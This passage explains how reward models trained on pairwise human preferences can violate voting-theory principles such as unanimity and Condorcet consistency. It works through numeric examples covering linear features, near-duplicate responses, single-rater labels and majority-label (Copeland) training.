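In the earlier example, raters prefer B to A 55–45, B to C 60–40, and A to C 80–20. Suppose C has 100 words, B has 200 and A has 300. A linear reward model whose only feature is length can rank them only from longest to shortest or from shortest to longest, so no pool of candidate responses can make it put B first, even though B is the Condorcet winner. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) uses a similar example to show that a linear reward can produce only two of the six possible rankings of three responses whose features lie on a line.

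The model gives longer responses a higher reward exactly when the chosen response is longer than the rejected one on average. If the pool contains only A and B, the chosen response is 10 words shorter on average, so the model learns to reward shorter responses and would give its highest reward to C, which no rater ranks first. If all three pairs are equally common, the chosen response is 43 words longer on average, and A gets the highest reward.

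When A and B are equally common, the switch happens once C makes up about 3.4% of the pool, compared with 20% with separate scores. Comparisons between A and C count double because A and C differ in length by 200 words instead of 100. Other features would give a different threshold, so shared parameters can make the ranking of two responses either more or less sensitive to the pool.

### How a unanimous preference can lose

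If every rater prefers one response to another, the collective ranking should agree. Standard voting rules meet this requirement, called unanimity or Pareto optimality. So does a Bradley–Terry model with a separate score for each response, for any pool of independently drawn pairs. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a linear reward model can violate unanimity, even if raters provide complete rankings and every pair counts equally.

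Their construction has two features and six responses, made up of three well-separated responses and a near-copy of each. In the version shown in the table, 70% of raters rank the responses a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, and the other 30% rank them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a.

| Response | Features | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 1.15 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 1.09 |
| b | (1, 1) | 0.61 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 0.56 |
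| c | (0, 0) | 0 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | −0.05 |

Everyone prefers c′ to c, but c gets the higher reward. The two groups disagree about every other pair, and the best compromise gives the first feature a weight of 0.53 and the second a weight of 0.08. Since c′ has slightly less of the first feature, it loses. The model predicts that 49% of raters prefer c′ to c, when all of them do. Correcting this would require weights that fit the widely separated pairs worse. (The published proof contains an incorrect parameter vector, but Nasipuri and colleagues note that the error can be corrected and the theorem stands.)

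The comparison distribution can also reverse this result. If raters compared c′ with c more than about 5.2 times as often as each of the other pairs, the model would rank c′ above c. With shared features, the choice of pairs can therefore determine whether the model's ranking matches a unanimous preference.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to limits on the size of the model's weights. When raters disagree, large weights increase the loss, because they make the model confident about comparisons that many raters decide the other way. The model therefore puts most of its limited weight on feature differences that are common or large. An explicit limit on the weights can have the same effect without any disagreement. In one of their examples, a single consistent rater compares three responses, and the best linear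 model with weights of fixed total size gets one of the three pairs wrong.

### Larger models and better-balanced data

A more flexible model can solve this problem in any particular example. But Hollender and Kraiczy prove that for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, there is another example where the problem remains. For degree d, their construction uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, provided that the parameters have a suitable limit. They conjecture that this result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the kind of network used for language models.

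These are worst cases, in which the responses are placed to use up all of the model's flexibility. A large reward model has far more parameters than any one prompt has candidate responses, although it uses the same parameters for every prompt. The theorems therefore show that size alone cannot guarantee unanimity, but they do not show that violations are common.

Nasipuri and colleagues provide some evidence from real preferences. They designed a linear reward model with a penalty for contradicting unanimous or majority preferences, and compared it with an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry fit on the Machine Deliberation dataset. Their model produced 16% fewer violations. The ordinary fit therefore does contradict some of these preferences, but the 16% figure combines unanimous preferences with bare majorities, and both models are linear.

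Changing the comparisons is another possible remedy. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward respects unanimity if the feature differences point equally often in every direction and all have the same length. Covering the directions equally is not enough if the lengths vary. A developer can easily rescale the lengths, but covering the directions equally may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. Even when both conditions hold, the model may not follow every majority.

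This changes what counts as a balanced pool. Even when every response has an equal share, most comparisons can still point in a few directions in feature space, for example if the candidates differ mainly in length. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open whether feature space has a natural standard of balance, or whether the comparisons should reflect the model's intended use.

### What a richer representation costs

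Features also determine which responses a model can tell apart, since two responses with the same features must get the same reward. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that when pairs are drawn independently, a reward model's loss above the theoretical minimum splits exactly into an embedding loss and an agreement cost. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same. The agreement cost arises because there may be no single set of scores that fits the preferences among the responses the model does distinguish.

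In their example, two-thirds of raters prefer y₁ to y₂, two-thirds prefer y₂ to y₃, and two-thirds prefer y₃ to y₁. If the features do not distinguish y₁ from y₃, the merged pair ties with y₂ on average. Equal scores fit that tie perfectly, so the whole excess is embedding loss. If the features distinguish all three, the embedding loss is zero, but the best scores are still equal because of the cycle. The predictions and total loss are the same in both cases, but the source of the loss differs.

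Dong and colleagues prove lower bounds for the two parts of the loss, which move in opposite directions as the representation becomes richer. They conclude that the best representation is often of intermediate size, and that training the features and the reward together may not find it. In their experiments, which included ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, total loss was often lowest at an intermediate size. But a richer representation can reproduce any scores that a coarser version of it allows. With unlimited data and no limit on the scores, the lowest achievable loss therefore cannot rise as the representation becomes richer, so the minima at intermediate sizes must come from imperfect fitting or some restriction on the scores. The result is a good reason not to expect better features to remove disagreement, but a weaker reason to prefer a coarse model.

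A merged group's win probability is the average of its members' win probabilities, weighted by their shares of the pool. If the model cannot tell B from C, it gives A a higher reward than either once C is more than a sixth as common as B. When A and B are equally common, this happens once C makes up more than about 7.7% of the pool.

### Near-duplicates with shared features

Merging near-duplicates solves only part of the problem. A copy with identical features gets the same reward as the original, but its comparisons remain in the training data and can still change the other responses' rewards, because the merged response has the combined weight of all its versions. Adding three copies of B gives the same fit as making B two-thirds of a pool of three responses. B still moves ahead of A, as it did when each copy had its own score.

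Copies with slightly different features give more weight to their region of feature space, because every comparison between a copy and a distant response repeats nearly the same feature difference. In the length example, adding versions of C with 95 and 105 words would strengthen the preference for long answers. Comparisons between the copies have little influence because their features barely differ, so the model may learn little about which wording raters prefer. In the "Describe Paris" experiment, a near-duplicate topic changed the network's favourite, which suggests that the extra weight can matter outside a linear model.

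### When one rater judges each pair

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works so well when it violates many principles of voting theory. They answer that, under common labelling practice, it satisfies two of them, Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency. Condorcet consistency requires the model to rank first any response that a majority prefers to each of the others. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority choices on all pairs form a ranking, the model reproduces that ranking.

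Xiao and colleagues assume that exactly one person judges each pair of responses, so every win probability in the data is 0 or 1 and the "majority" for each pair is that one person's choice. Different people may judge different pairs, and even one person's choices may form a cycle. The analysis also gives each response its own score.

This is compatible with the Borda theorem. When each pair counts once, a response's Borda score depends only on its number of wins. A response that won all its comparisons has the most wins, and if the choices form a ranking, the number of wins falls by one at each step. (Strictly, the score of a response that never loses has no finite best value, but the order is clear.)

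The guarantee applies to the recorded labels, not to the population of raters. Suppose three randomly chosen people each judge a different pair among A, B and C. B is the population's Condorcet winner, but A wins both of its comparisons, and so is the Condorcet winner of the labels, 36% of the time, compared with 33% for B and 8% for C. The choices form a cycle in the remaining 23% of cases.

A network also trains on many prompts at once. If it learns the same kinds of response across prompts, the single labels average out to the population's win probabilities. The trained model then ranks those kinds by their Borda scores, provided that its features distinguish the kinds and nothing else. The result from Xiao and colleagues therefore explains how a model can match the labels for one prompt, but not why it would match the majority preference of a wider population.

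Unanimity can still fail under Xiao and colleagues' assumption. If the three labels form a cycle, all three responses get the same reward, even though the only person who compared y₁ with y₂ preferred y₁. Xiao and colleagues call the majority guarantees "largely incidental" because the guarantees result from developers paying for only one label per pair.

### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

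Xiao and colleagues recommend training on the majority's choice when several people judge each pair, and Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments already do this. Using the majority's choice replaces every win probability above one half with 1 and every one below one half with 0. If all responses have equal shares of the pool, a response's Borda score then depends only on how many majority contests it wins, so training amounts to the Copeland rule.

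The rule satisfies unanimity and both majority principles when each response has its own score and every rater ranks all the responses. This guarantee is weaker when the scores depend on shared features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove that a linear model trained on majority labels reproduces the majority's ranking if a linear reward can express that ranking. But they prove that any linear rule that uses only which response the majority prefers in each pair must sometimes violate unanimity.

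They propose a rule that avoids this by filling the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the response with the most majority wins among those that some linear reward could put there without contradicting the places already filled or any unanimous preference. The rule requires the majority's choice for every pair on a fixed list of responses, which is much more than most preference datasets contain.

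The pool does not affect the ranking under the Copeland rule when majority preferences contain no cycle and every pair sometimes appears. One ranking then agrees with every majority label, and the loss can approach zero only if the scores reproduce that ranking, however often each pair appears. For A, B and C, the order is always B, A, C.

When majority preferences form a cycle, the winner depends on the mix of responses in the candidate pool. In the Paris population, each of the three topics beats one other, so all three tie if they are equally common. If a second description of food is added, art comes first because it beats both food descriptions. Even a slight excess of food would put art first, because the size of each majority doesn't affect the result.

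Real majority labels also come from only a few people. Suppose three randomly chosen raters judge each pair, and the network learns the average result over many prompts. B then beats A in 57% of majority labels, B beats C in 65%, and A beats C in 90%. Because these preferences are still mixed, the model ranks the three kinds of response by Borda score. A comes first once C makes up about 23% of the pool, only slightly more than the 20% needed with individual votes. With 101 raters per pair, C would need to be about 94% of the pool.
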